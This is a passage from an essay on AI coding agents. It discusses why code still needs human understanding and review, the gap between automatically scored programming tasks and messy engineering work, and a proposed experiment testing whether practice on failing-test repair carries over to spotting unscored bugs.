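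A company also has to keep changing a program after accepting it, so someone needs to understand the code. Mathematicians can accept Alpöge's proof before anyone understands it, because it will stay true. He released no readable paper with it, and written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Checking code also takes people's time. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) lists a study, reported by Ars Technica in October, in which coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because human reviewers couldn't keep up.

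In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) counts this gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest open questions in forecasting general intelligence. Karpathy gives a commercial reason for the present unevenness as well as the technical one: companies concentrate on programming because it is valuable. One way they could close the gap is to build automatic scores for more of an engineer's work, as FrontierCode's maintainers have begun to do with their lists of requirements. People would have to keep supplying scores for each new kind of work.

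Alternatively, practice on automatically scored work may also improve work without automatic scores. A test could compare two versions of a model that differ only in how much they practised repairing programs with failing tests. Both would use an unfamiliar application and report what is wrong with it. If the version with more practice also noticed more bugs like Focalboard's empty sidebar, its training would have carried over to a judgement that no test had scored. If it was only better at repairing programs with failing tests, Sutskever's comparison with the overtrained student would fit.
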